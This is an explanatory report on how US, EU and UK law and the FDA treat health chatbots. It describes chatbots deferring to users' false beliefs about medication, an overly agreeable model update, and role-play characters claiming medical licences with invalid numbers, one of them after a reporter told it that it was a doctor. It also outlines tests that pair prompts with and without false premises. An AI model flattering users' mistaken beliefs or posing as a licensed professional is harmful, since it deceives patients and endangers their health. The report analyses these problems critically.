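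Benchmarking means running large numbers of standard tests without real patients. Innolitics lists ten elements, and companies would choose among them based on the device's purpose and risk. Three elements cover safety, four cover clinical skill, two cover how consistently the device performs across wordings and groups of people, and one covers agentic behaviour.

Several of these elements could catch a bad premise. The one on information gathering covers follow-up questions, which matter when the user has left something out. It also covers premature closure, or settling on an explanation too early, as when a chatbot accepts the tablets as the only possible cause of dizziness. Another covers implausible numbers, such as a mistyped blood pressure reading. A safety element tests whether the device resists giving too much reassurance and how quickly it recognises an emergency as a conversation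 develops.

But none of the ten elements is specifically about a user's mistaken belief, and a company could choose tests that mostly avoid the problem. The element on robustness, for instance, involves rewording and repeating questions, and a chatbot that recommended magnesium for every rewording of version B would be consistent. The element on staying within scope covers emotional manipulation and long conversations that drift off the device's subject, but all five messages in version C are about treating blood pressure. The FDA could close this gap by asking for paired prompts, with and without a false belief, on the questions where a wrong answer would do the most harm.

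Clinical confirmation then checks the device under more realistic conditions. The FDA describes five approaches to this and does not expect every device to need a prospective study, in which researchers enrol people and follow what happens to them.

| Approach | How it works | Could it test a premise? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device answers messages that real patients sent in the past | Yes, but the patient cannot reply to its answers |
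| Shadow deployment | The device runs alongside real care, and its outputs stay hidden | Yes, with the same limit |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors talk to the device | Yes, if the script includes a false belief and the actor defends it |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge its handling of real cases | Only if they see the user's messages and look for the mistake |
| Prospective study | People use the device, and researchers record what happens | Yes, including what people do afterwards |

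Standardised patients are the best match for version C because an actor can keep arguing for as long as the test requires. A prospective study would show whether real people follow the advice, which a test with actors can't. The Oxford study by Bean and colleagues suggests this matters, since models did far better alone than when people used them.

A study that only collected real messages could easily include too few questions that need redirecting. About one in thirty of the Reddit exchanges that Sambara and colleagues examined contained a question that the clinician had to redirect. At that rate, 300 messages would include about ten. Even if the device handled all ten correctly, its true failure rate on such questions could be as high as 26%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. Companies would need to add more of these cases deliberately.

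The standard for passing is also unsettled. For questions with no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a "median clinician in practice". A device would probably do better on either comparison if it corrected false premises, because clinicians routinely do so. Researchers should give the device and the clinicians the same information, because a clinician who can take the person's blood pressure has an advantage.

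### Monitoring after release

The FDA also describes three ways to monitor a device once people are using it. Companies could repeat the benchmark tests periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, or look for signs that performance is slipping as the underlying model or its users change.

Repeating the benchmark after a model update would help only if its questions included false premises. OpenAI's routine tests failed to detect that a GPT-4o update had made the model overly agreeable. A health product built on such a model could have kept the same average score on neutral questions while becoming much easier to talk into giving bad advice.

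Many health products use a model from another developer, which can update it without asking, so the company selling the product may not know that the model has changed. The FDA is considering voluntary, confidential files in which model developers would describe their models and commit to announcing updates. It concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information. The company selling the device would remain responsible for showing that it is safe.

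Clinicians could spot accepted premises more directly by reviewing whole conversations. If one in thirty conversations is worth examining, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 33. Reviewers could find more by focusing on conversations in which the user disagreed with the chatbot, as in version C.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release if monitoring afterwards were stronger. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before release tests only one version of a model and can bankrupt a small company. The firm has a commercial interest here too, but its point about versions is sound. But monitoring finds errors only after someone has received the advice, and it can miss some harms. A person who stops their tablets and has a stroke two months later may never tell the chatbot, so the conversation logs would not show the stroke.

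Lenz adds that the FDA has already said in other guidance that data collected after release can make up for some uncertainty before release. In her firm's experience, the agency has been reluctant to accept that tradeoff in practice.

### What the commenters wanted

According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the FDA received more than 500 comments, with competing views on how to regulate these devices. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the comments came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

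The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include AI developers and device manufacturers, supports the two axes in principle. It mainly objects that companies and FDA reviewers have no consistent way to place a product on them. The Chamber accepts that a disclaimer does not make an answer less directive, but it wants the FDA to explain what does make one less directive, with objective criteria and worked examples from different areas of medicine. Otherwise, two companies could describe similar products differently.

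This criticism is hard to dispute. Reasonable reviewers could disagree about whether the third answer in version C is information or direction. Worked examples would have to include the earlier messages, because the same sentence about magnesium means something different to a student than to someone who has just stopped taking their tablets.

The Chamber also worries about sharp boundaries, where a small difference in description brings a large difference in regulation. Companies might then design products with the boundary in mind rather than the risk. A continuum reduces this problem among devices but not at the biggest boundary, the one between devices and other products. The Chamber wants the FDA to decide first whether each function meets the existing legal definition of a device.

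The Chamber also objects to treating software as riskier simply because patients use it. It contrasts a tool that offers information to discuss at a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. It argues that the assessment of risk should depend on how the output leads to a medical decision, including whether a qualified person reviews the advice first.

That is a reasonable test, and a chatbot giving information about poison ivy would easily pass it. But for advice about prescriptions, the test mostly supports the FDA's concern. A chatbot can offer information for an appointment in five weeks, but the person can act on it tonight without anyone reviewing it. The FDA could presume that patient-facing functions carry more risk and let companies rebut that presumption with evidence about their safeguards.

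*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that clinicians' groups urged the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these products, since the makers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. Doctors have an obvious interest in this position, but it is still persuasive for consumer chatbots, where often no doctor knows that the conversation took place. The American Medical Association (AMA) has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and leaves room for innovation, which most of the other commenters could probably support.

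### Can the FDA regulate competence?

US states license doctors for general competence, so they may treat a very wide range of conditions and face discipline for doing it badly. The FDA has no equivalent licence to give. It authorises a device for a particular intended use, on evidence that the device is safe and effective for that use. Passing something like a medical exam would therefore not by itself entitle a chatbot to give general medical advice.

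The agency seems aware of the problem. In a passage quoted by RAPS, it says its approach is inspired "at a high level" by how clinicians are credentialed, and that it would adapt the approach to device law. The Chamber would prefer to replace the idea of general competence with tests of specific tasks, such as gathering relevant information, recognising when someone needs urgent care and responding properly to new information. These tests would suit version C well if they also checked whether the chatbot can tell new information from an old argument repeated more firmly.

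Lenz considers the proposed tests, benchmarking and clinical confirmation, essentially the same as the verification and validation that device makers already carry out, and they appear to fit the FDA's existing processes. Her more basic criticism is that the FDA does not discuss how to write product requirements for software with such varied outputs. Companies normally use written requirements to set the standard for passing a test. Unless those requirements say that a chatbot must correct dangerous beliefs, accepting one does not count as a failure.

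The monitoring proposals have a weaker legal basis, and Lenz thinks they may require new powers. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, has taken the opposite position on generative AI in general. According to RAPS, it considers the current framework probably sufficient and argues that new powers are unnecessary until someone shows a gap. The two positions are similar for products that are clearly devices, but neither would settle whether a general-purpose chatbot is a device.

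### Policy by example

Comments closed on October 19, 2026. On November 3, Reuter's report described the FDA as planning to develop a policy, and a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the paper would inform future guidance. Law firms are already advising clients based on the paper. Crowell & Moring urges companies that had considered their AI tools outside the FDA's jurisdiction to reconsider, especially if the tools give patients health information. The advice is prudent, though the FDA has not changed the rules those companies relied on.

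The FDA's decisions on the first chatbots it reviews could set expectations before it issues any guidance. Covington notes that the agency began accepting plans for future changes to AI devices in 2020, several years before Congress authorised such plans.

Sources differ on whether the FDA has already authorised a device that uses generative AI. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices and finds that none appears to use it. Innolitics says that UpDoc, which the FDA cleared on December 23, 2025, includes a language model. By its account, UpDoc holds a conversation with the user while a fixed protocol runs underneath and a clinician supervises. The sources may differ because the generative part handles only the conversation. A patient could still give a system like this a false reading, but arguing with it for five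 messages should not change what the protocol recommends.

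## How do US states, the European Union and the United Kingdom regulate health chatbots?

The FDA regulates medical products, but each US state decides who may work as a doctor there. A state can therefore act against a chatbot without showing that it is a medical device. The European Union and the United Kingdom rely mainly on device law. Whether that law applies depends on the purpose the maker gives the software, much as it does under US federal law.

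### Licensing in US states

State medical practice laws generally prohibit people from practising medicine without a licence or falsely implying that they have one. Practising usually means diagnosing or treating a particular person, so the publisher of a medical encyclopedia does not need a licence. Falsely implying that one has a licence is illegal even if the advice is good.

Legislators wrote medical licensing laws for people, and a chatbot can't hold a licence. If a state treated every personal answer about symptoms as the practice of medicine, it would outlaw much of what people use health chatbots for. States have mostly acted against false claims of holding a licence, because these are much easier to prove.

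The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), which the governor approved on October 11, 2025, extends the state's bans on false professional titles to companies that develop or deploy AI. It applies to a product's "advertising or functionality" and also prohibits wording that implies a licensed human is providing the advice. Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, and the boards that license health professionals can go to court to stop it. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy's *California’s AB 489 Signed into Law* (2025).

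The word "functionality" matters because a chatbot may call itself a doctor even if the company never does. But the law does not cover the quality of the advice, so a chatbot could tell someone to replace their blood pressure tablets with magnesium and still comply, provided it did not suggest that a licensed person was behind the recommendation.

Under an earlier California law, in force since January 2025, a clinic, health facility or doctor's office that uses generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information must disclose this and explain how to reach a human. Messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed are exempt. The law applies to healthcare providers, so it would require a clinic to label an automated message about dizziness, but it would not require OpenAI to label the same words in ChatGPT.

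A newer bill, AB 1979, deals more directly with clinical work. The July 2, 2026 version would stop AI from performing clinical functions independently or directing unlicensed staff in work that requires a licence, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). It would also require health facilities, clinics and group practices to protect their clinicians' independent judgement when they use decision support. The bill mainly covers care inside health organisations and would probably do little to regulate consumer chatbots.

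Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, applies only to mental health. It prohibits companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but not to make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) also lists Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont.

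The Illinois law applies to a company that sells AI therapy in the state even if the company discloses that its therapist is a program. The law exempts self-help material that does not purport to offer therapy, so how the company describes its product still matters. It is unclear how the law applies to a general-purpose chatbot that discusses someone's depression for an hour every night but never calls this therapy.

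### Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI

Character.AI is a website and app where people talk to invented characters, many created by other users. Pennsylvania sued the site's owner, Character Technologies, on May 1, 2026. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

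The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The chatbot, Emilie, mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess if medication would help, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid licence number. By April 17, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

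The state argues that the company is practising medicine unlawfully by letting the character present itself as a licensed doctor. Under Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act, a court can order someone to stop without proof that anyone was injured. This helps the state considerably, because it is often hard to prove that a conversation made an illness worse. Governor Josh Shapiro's administration is also seeking a preliminary injunction, which would stop the conduct while the case continues.

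According to Entrepreneur, Character.AI says it uses "robust disclaimers" to tell users that the characters are not real people and that they should not rely on them for professional advice. No published ruling appears to have settled the dispute. The law firm Troutman (2026) expects it to raise several new legal questions. One is probably whether a company practises medicine when software on its site plays a doctor, especially if a user designed the character.

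The news organisation Spotlight PA tested popular companion and role-playing chatbots and got false Pennsylvania licence numbers on five sites besides Emilie's (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*). ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed in the same circumstances. Pennsylvania's argument about false licences therefore doesn't apply to the chatbots that most people use for health questions, unless those chatbots behave differently in other conversations.

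In one of these tests, a Replika character first said that it couldn't give medical advice and recommended a healthcare provider. It supplied a licence number only after the reporter told the character that it was a doctor. Kindroid, another of the five companies, argued that its model simply produces plausible details to match a role, as it would invent a patient's history.

That is a fair description of how the model works, but it is a weak defence under a law like California's, which prohibits the wording whatever the reason for it. It is more relevant to whether anyone was deceived. A user who has just typed "you are a doctor" knows where the idea came from, but one who finds Emilie by searching for "psychiatry" may not, particularly if they are unwell.

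### Florida's case against OpenAI

In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1, 2026, the state accuses OpenAI of breaking its law on deceptive and unfair trade practices and of creating a public nuisance. Much of the complaint concerns children and violence. On health, the state alleges that OpenAI's social media posts promote ChatGPT as a way to manage one's healthcare without disclosing that it can be wrong. Florida makes no comparable claim about a false licence.

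The state cites the death of Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager, to show that this is dangerous. It alleges that ChatGPT told him he could safely combine kratom, a herbal supplement, with the anti-anxiety drug Xanax. It also cites the Oxford study by Bean and colleagues as evidence that AI misdiagnosed people as often as they misdiagnosed themselves. OpenAI could reply that the study tested older models and that the errors were partly due to information people left out.

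Florida's suit against OpenAI is still at an early stage. *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a federal judge decided in September that the case belongs in state court. If Florida wins on the health claims, OpenAI may have to change its advertising or add warnings. A company that gave the same advice but promised less would be harder to sue on this basis.

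### Intended purpose and Rule 11 in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has applied since May 2021. It covers software that the maker intends for purposes such as diagnosing, predicting, monitoring or treating disease. The MDR defines that purpose by the maker's material, including the label, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. General-purpose software is not a medical device, even when people use it in healthcare, and neither is software for lifestyle and well-being.

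*Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Ong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the MDR's application to language models without a clear medical purpose is unclear. An app built on such a model qualifies as a medical device if its developer gives it a medical purpose. US regulators may also consider a company's knowledge of unadvertised uses, so the US rule leaves more room than the EU definition to argue from how people actually use a product.

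If software is a device, Rule 11 of the MDR sets its risk class. For software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, the class depends on what those decisions could do to a patient:

- class III if they could cause death or an irreversible decline in health
- class IIb if they could cause a serious decline in health or lead to surgery
- class IIa in other cases

Software that monitors the body is graded on a similar scale, and all other software is class I. The maker of a class I program can usually declare for itself that the product meets the rules. For class IIa and above, the maker needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks the maker's evidence. Software that gives patients treatment advice therefore almost always needs an outside assessment in the EU, if it counts as a medical device.

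The main official guidance, MDCG 2019-11, dates from 2019, and EU and national authorities revised it in June 2025. Under it, device software must do more than store, transmit or search for information, and must do so for the benefit of individual patients. A chatbot that writes an answer about one person's dizziness would easily meet both conditions, so whether it counts as a device depends in practice on whether it has a medical purpose.

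The AI Act, a separate EU law from 2024, builds on these classes. As Ong and colleagues explain, an AI system that is a device in class IIa or higher is generally also "high-risk" under the Act. Its maker must then meet further requirements, such as those on training data, human oversight and record-keeping. As of December 2026, these requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act as passed applies them from August 2, 2027, and the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them by up to a year.

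The Commission also proposed changes to the MDR in December 2025. These would relax Rule 11 and move medical devices out of the part of the AI Act under which the high-risk duties apply directly. Fewer programs would then need assessment by a notified body.

Other parts of the AI Act already apply to general-purpose chatbots. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them, give information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale harm to public health. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Companies must also tell people that they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. None of these duties sets a standard for individual answers about medicines.

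### The United Kingdom's older rules

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. Great Britain still uses regulations from 2002, which implemented older EU directives, while Northern Ireland follows the MDR. As in the EU, the maker's labelling, instructions and promotional material determine a device's intended purpose.

In March 2023, the MHRA said that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but that one developed, adapted or promoted for a medical purpose probably is. The agency warns that a statement such as "this product is not a medical device" does not help if the maker implies medical uses elsewhere.

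Decision support software usually counts as a medical device in the UK if it applies automated reasoning, which can be as simple as a calculation. Ong and colleagues compare how the UK, the EU and the United States would treat a program that turns a conversation between doctor and patient into clinical notes. They consider it a "probable" device in the UK, a "possible" one in the EU and not a device in the United States. These are the researchers' judgements, not official decisions, but they show how similar definitions can lead to different results.

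The biggest practical difference from the EU is in the risk classes. The 2002 regulations have no equivalent of Rule 11, so more health software can be class I in Great Britain. For example, Babylon Health's symptom-checking chatbot was on the British market as a class I device, without the independent assessment that Rule 11 would normally require.

The MHRA has long planned to move such software into higher classes. In June 2025, new regulations in Great Britain strengthened makers' duties to monitor devices after sale and report serious incidents. In September 2025, the agency set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise on a new framework, with recommendations due in 2026. It also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which developers and regulators test how the rules might apply to difficult AI products.

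### Version B under each set of rules

Suppose a general-purpose chatbot answers version B, the request for supplements to replace blood pressure tablets, by recommending magnesium and beetroot juice.

| Rule | What it turns on | Result for version B |
|---|---|---|
| California, AB 489 | What the maker and the chatbot say about a licence | No violation unless the chatbot implies that a licensed person is advising |
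| Illinois, AI therapy | Whether the service is therapy, partly judged by how the company presents it | Does not apply to advice about blood pressure |
| Pennsylvania, Medical Practice Act | In the Character.AI case, what the chatbot says about itself | A false licence would bring it within the state's argument; advice alone is untested |
| Florida, consumer protection | What the company promises, compared with what the product does | Possible evidence that health advertising misleads people |
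| EU, device rules | The purpose the maker states | Not a device without a medical purpose; otherwise at least class IIa |
| EU, AI Act | The type of model, or the device's risk class | General duties for the model's developer, but no standard for this answer |
| UK, device rules | The purpose the maker states or implies | As in the EU, but possibly class I |

Device law in the EU and UK depends mainly on what the maker says about the product. US state laws focus more on what the chatbot says, mostly about itself. California's law would prohibit a chatbot from posing as a cardiologist even if its advice were excellent, but a chatbot that recommends supplements without claiming to be a doctor may break none of these rules.

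Once a chatbot counts as a medical device in the EU, its maker must reduce the risks of foreseeable misuse and monitor the product after sale. The AI Act will add a similar duty for high-risk systems. A company selling a chatbot for managing high blood pressure, for example, would have to expect that some users will have decided to stop taking their tablets, and show how the chatbot responds to them.

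Read literally, Rule 11 would also put such a product in class III, the highest class, because of the risk of a fatal or disabling stroke. The maker could argue for a lower class because the chatbot only informs the decision and a single missed dose rarely does lasting damage. Even if it succeeded, a notified body would still have to assess the product. A general-purpose chatbot could answer the same question without that assessment.

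### Health apps without approval

Many developers have sold health chatbots without going through this process. On November 7, 2024, researchers searched the Google, Apple and GPT stores for health products built on language models, and added others from the web and their own files. They listed 16 examples, including 11 for the general public, and found none approved as a medical device under EU or US rules. The list was a selection, and some of the products, such as one that provided general health information, may not have needed approval. But Ong and colleagues report that developers continue to release unapproved apps that meet the EU and US definitions of a medical device.

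One of the most popular apps was Health Tracker: BP Monitor, from a company in Hong Kong, with an estimated 5 million downloads by June 2024. It recorded blood pressure and offered an "AI Doctor" that used GPT-4 to discuss diagnoses and treatments. Users saw a notice that the app did not replace professional advice, then chose between characters presented as medical specialists. The researchers considered the app a medical device because of its claimed purpose.

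They tested it with a message from someone who had just taken a long flight and had chest pain, nausea, anxiety and shortness of breath. The AI Doctor suggested jet lag and recommended rest, fluids and light exercise. It did not mention pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that becomes more likely after a long flight and can kill quickly. The user's premise about the flight was true and should have made the answer more urgent, but the app used it as a harmless explanation for the symptoms.

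The MDR already covers an app like this, so its presence in European app stores suggests weak enforcement more than a gap in the law. To enforce it, national authorities would have to find thousands of small apps, many from developers abroad. Acting through app stores is easier, and EU guidance from June 2025 sets out the stores' responsibilities for medical software.

### Would device rules keep useful tools from the public?

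Critics of device regulation argue that it is too slow and expensive for software that changes every few weeks. They expect developers to release products in less regulated countries. Some researchers doubt that a language model can get approval at all, because its outputs vary and nobody can fully explain them. If they are right, requiring approval would amount to a ban.

OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT Health in January 2026 gives this argument some support. The company left the EU and the UK out of the early release, so people there could not connect their medical records while some Americans could. But OpenAI did not cite device law as the reason, and European privacy rules are another plausible one. Narrower products can also get approval. Prof. Valmed, a German program that uses a language model to support doctors' decisions, received EU certification in class IIb in 2025.

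The argument also depends on the delayed tools helping people, but the chatbots in the Oxford study did not. A delay does patients little harm if the product doesn't improve their decisions, though it could do a lot of harm if the product would reliably get people with chest pain to hospital.

A stronger criticism is that rules based on stated purpose put the burden on the wrong companies. A small firm that builds a careful blood pressure chatbot and describes it honestly must pay for clinical evidence and an outside assessment. A large company can answer the same questions with a general-purpose chatbot and avoid both requirements, provided it makes no medical claims. As a result, patients would probably get advice about their tablets from a chatbot that nobody had assessed for that use.

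Regulators could reduce this difference by making approval cheaper for the small firm, for example with a lower risk class or a supervised trial. They could also treat what a chatbot regularly tells people as evidence of its purpose. The rules would then cover the large company, but they could also make every popular general-purpose chatbot a medical device, even for the millions of harmless questions about sore throats. A narrower rule would apply only to high-risk functions, such as advice on stopping a prescription, and require the company to test them.

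## Does liability law treat a chatbot answer as information, a product or professional advice?

Someone who stops their blood pressure tablets on a chatbot's advice and then has a stroke usually has to sue for compensation, because regulators rarely provide it. In the United States, they would sue mainly under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which differs from state to state. What they must prove depends on how the court classifies the chatbot's answer.

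| Classification | What the claimant must prove | Hardest part against a chatbot company |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The publisher had a duty to take care and broke it, which caused the injury | The duty, because courts seldom impose one on publishers |
| Product | The product had a defect in its design, manufacture or warnings, which caused the injury | That the software counts as a product |
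| Professional advice | A professional relationship existed, and advice below the standard of a competent professional caused the injury | The relationship |

Product claims appeal to claimants because most US states apply strict liability to defective products, so the claimant doesn't have to show that the company was careless. Claimants can also make several kinds of claim at once. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide allege defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence, as well as unfair competition.

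### The mushroom guide

Two mushroom enthusiasts needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. They sued its American publisher, Putnam, and lost. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, Judge Sneed (1991) wrote for a federal appeals court that a book's physical form may be a product, but its ideas and expression are not. He feared that liability without fault would discourage people from sharing ideas. The claimants proposed limiting this liability to books that give instructions for dangerous activities, but Sneed thought courts could not draw that line clearly.

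The negligence claim failed because publishers have no duty to investigate the accuracy of their books. Judge Sneed also refused to require a warning that the guide might be incomplete, because Putnam would have had to check the facts to know what to warn about.

Some of the earlier cases he cites concern health information. A nursing student was injured after trying a constipation remedy from a textbook, a reader of *The Last Chance Diet* died of complications from the diet, and Planned Parenthood issued a contraceptive pamphlet containing a misstatement. The courts held none of the publishers liable.

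A chatbot company would like the protection Putnam received in *Winter*, but Putnam bought finished copies from a British publisher and neither wrote nor edited the text. OpenAI's software composes the answers, which makes the company look more like an author, and *Winter* does not protect authors in the same way. OpenAI can't read every answer before a user does, but it can test and change how its model behaves.

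A publisher can also take on a duty voluntarily. Sneed cites a case in which *Good Housekeeping* magazine was liable for a defective product because it had examined the product and given it a seal of approval. A company that advertises how carefully doctors tested its health chatbot might take on a similar duty.

Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT produced a false accusation about him. OpenAI argued that the person using ChatGPT knew the output was false and that the terms of use warn about errors, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024). A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. This defence would be less useful against a patient who believed the answer and acted on it.

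### The aeronautical charts

The mushroom hunters' best argument came from cases about air crashes. On a snowy night in December 1972, a jet preparing to land flew into Johnson Hill in New York State, killing everyone on board. The hill is 2,257 feet high, but the airport's approach chart omitted it and showed a nearby 1,991-foot hill instead. The plane was at about 2,140 feet, high enough to clear the hill on the chart.

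Justice Gates (1985), writing for a California appeals court in *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen & Co*, held that the publisher's chart was a product. The jury had found the crew negligent and the publisher not negligent. The appeals court sent the case back because the trial judge had wrongly kept the jury from considering strict liability.

Using somebody else's data did not protect the publisher in another 1985 case, *Brocklesby v. United States*. The publisher's chart used government data, according to the legal blog post *Spatial Products* (2008), but a federal appeals court still treated the chart as a product. A chatbot company that blamed an error on its training text would face a similar objection.

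Sneed distinguished these cases in *Winter* by comparing a chart to a compass and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use one. He added that software might belong with the compass if it fails to produce the result its makers designed it to produce. A chatbot's answer consists of words, like the guide, but the person in version B of the blood pressure example may use it as a pilot uses a chart, to decide what to do in the next few hours.

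Another test is whether the company mass-produces what it supplies. Gates quotes an earlier ruling that distinguished charts, which the company sold in large numbers, from data supplied under "individually-tailored service arrangements". I think chatbot software is more like the charts, even though its answers can differ, because a chatbot company offers the same software to millions of people on the same terms and no employee adapts it to each of them. The company could argue, however, that it tailors every answer to the user.

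### Design defects and warnings

California has two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, it is defective if the design's dangers outweigh its benefits. Once a claimant presents enough evidence that the design caused the injury, the company must justify the design. The jury considers how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what it would have cost.

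The parents in *Raine* rely on the consumer expectations test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). That test is hard to apply to health advice because users differ in how accurate they expect a chatbot to be. The risk-benefit test suits version B better. The person could argue that the model would have been safer if the company had given users' approval less weight in training. OpenAI's withdrawal of the overly agreeable GPT-4o update would help show that a safer design was feasible. The company could reply with evidence like that of Chen and colleagues, whose models refused more valid requests after being trained to refuse illogical ones.

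A company's own standards can also count against it. Jeppesen instructed staff in its production manual to choose the highest points when they could not show them all, but the chart showed lower ones instead. If a developer publishes a rule that its model should correct dangerous mistakes, a claimant could use that rule against the developer in the same way.

In a failure-to-warn claim, the defect is inadequate information about a danger. Most chatbots already tell users that they can make mistakes. A claimant would have to argue that this warning is too general because it doesn't tell users that the chatbot's answers may agree with a mistaken belief about their medicine. The claimant must also show that the lack of a proper warning caused the injury, and a more specific warning might not have changed what the person did.

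### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed. At that stage, Conway had to assume the complaint's factual allegations were true, so the ruling did not establish that the app was defective or caused Setzer's death.

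Conway ruled that Character.AI is a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included a failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of a way to report problems, and characters that imitated human mannerisms. She relied partly on a Florida crash case in which the claimant said that Lyft's app had distracted the driver. She acknowledged that courts disagree about whether online platforms are products, and that a California court had found Facebook more like a service.

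The negligence claim survived too. Conway found no authority for the argument that the company had custody or control of Sewell, as a hospital has of a patient. But she accepted that the company owed a duty because, on the alleged facts, it had released software with a foreseeable risk of harm that it could control. A claimant in a health case could use this reasoning without showing that the chatbot was anything like a doctor.

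The title of law firm Morrison Foerster's note on the case, *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, is broader than the ruling, which excludes ideas and expressions. That exclusion matters a great deal for health advice because a model's tendency to agree with users shows up only in its words, whereas an age check is separate from anything a character writes. The claimant in version B would argue that the tendency is a design defect, and could support this argument with results from paired-prompt tests. The company would argue that the model's sentences are ideas about magnesium.

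### Decisions since *Garcia*

The parties in *Garcia* agreed to settle in January 2026, so an appeals court is unlikely to review the ruling. Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this may give claimants false hope. But Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes the ruling as part of a trend of courts extending their analysis of social media design to AI.

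Later decisions have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. In February 2026, Judge Murphy ordered a group of California suits against OpenAI to proceed together (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The group has twelve cases, mostly about delusions, suicide and other psychological harm (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In April, a federal judge refused to pause or dismiss a related suit about a murder and suicide, but the decision depended on the suit's overlap with the state cases (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The San Francisco cases were still undecided at the start of December (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*).

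OpenAI still argues that ChatGPT is not a product. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company makes this argument in three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, where it also argues that a chatbot company isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information. The argument about crime would not help much in a health case, where the injured person is the one who relied on the answer.

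Some claimants can bring a case that doesn't depend on how the court classifies a chatbot's answer. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, and dangerous medical advice is among the harms they allege. Their main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. A state can try to prove that from the company's own statements.

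People harmed by health advice also have an advantage over those suing about addiction, because their injuries can be physical, such as a stroke. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes a case against the gambling company DraftKings in which a federal court dismissed addiction claims because New York product liability law requires physical injury.

### Free speech

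The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, including through court judgments. In *Garcia*, the defendants argued that the amendment barred every claim because users have a right to receive the characters' output. Judge Conway let the company rely on its users' rights but was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech.

She reasoned that the defendants had compared chatbots to video games and social media without explaining why words assembled by a language model express anything. She drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a platform hands decisions to an AI tool. The answer may differ for developers who deliberately train a model to take a particular position. A company could also produce better evidence at trial.

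The free speech argument against liability has some force for health information. If a company had to pay for every wrong sentence about medicines, it might stop its chatbot from discussing them at all, even to warn people that they need to go to hospital. But a court can require a company to fix a chatbot's dangerous tendency to agree with users without banning any idea about blood pressure. According to Mondaq, courts have declined to treat the First Amendment as a complete bar to failure-to-warn claims.

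### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a Reddit user recommends magnesium instead of blood pressure tablets, Reddit is generally immune from a claim over the post, but the user is not.

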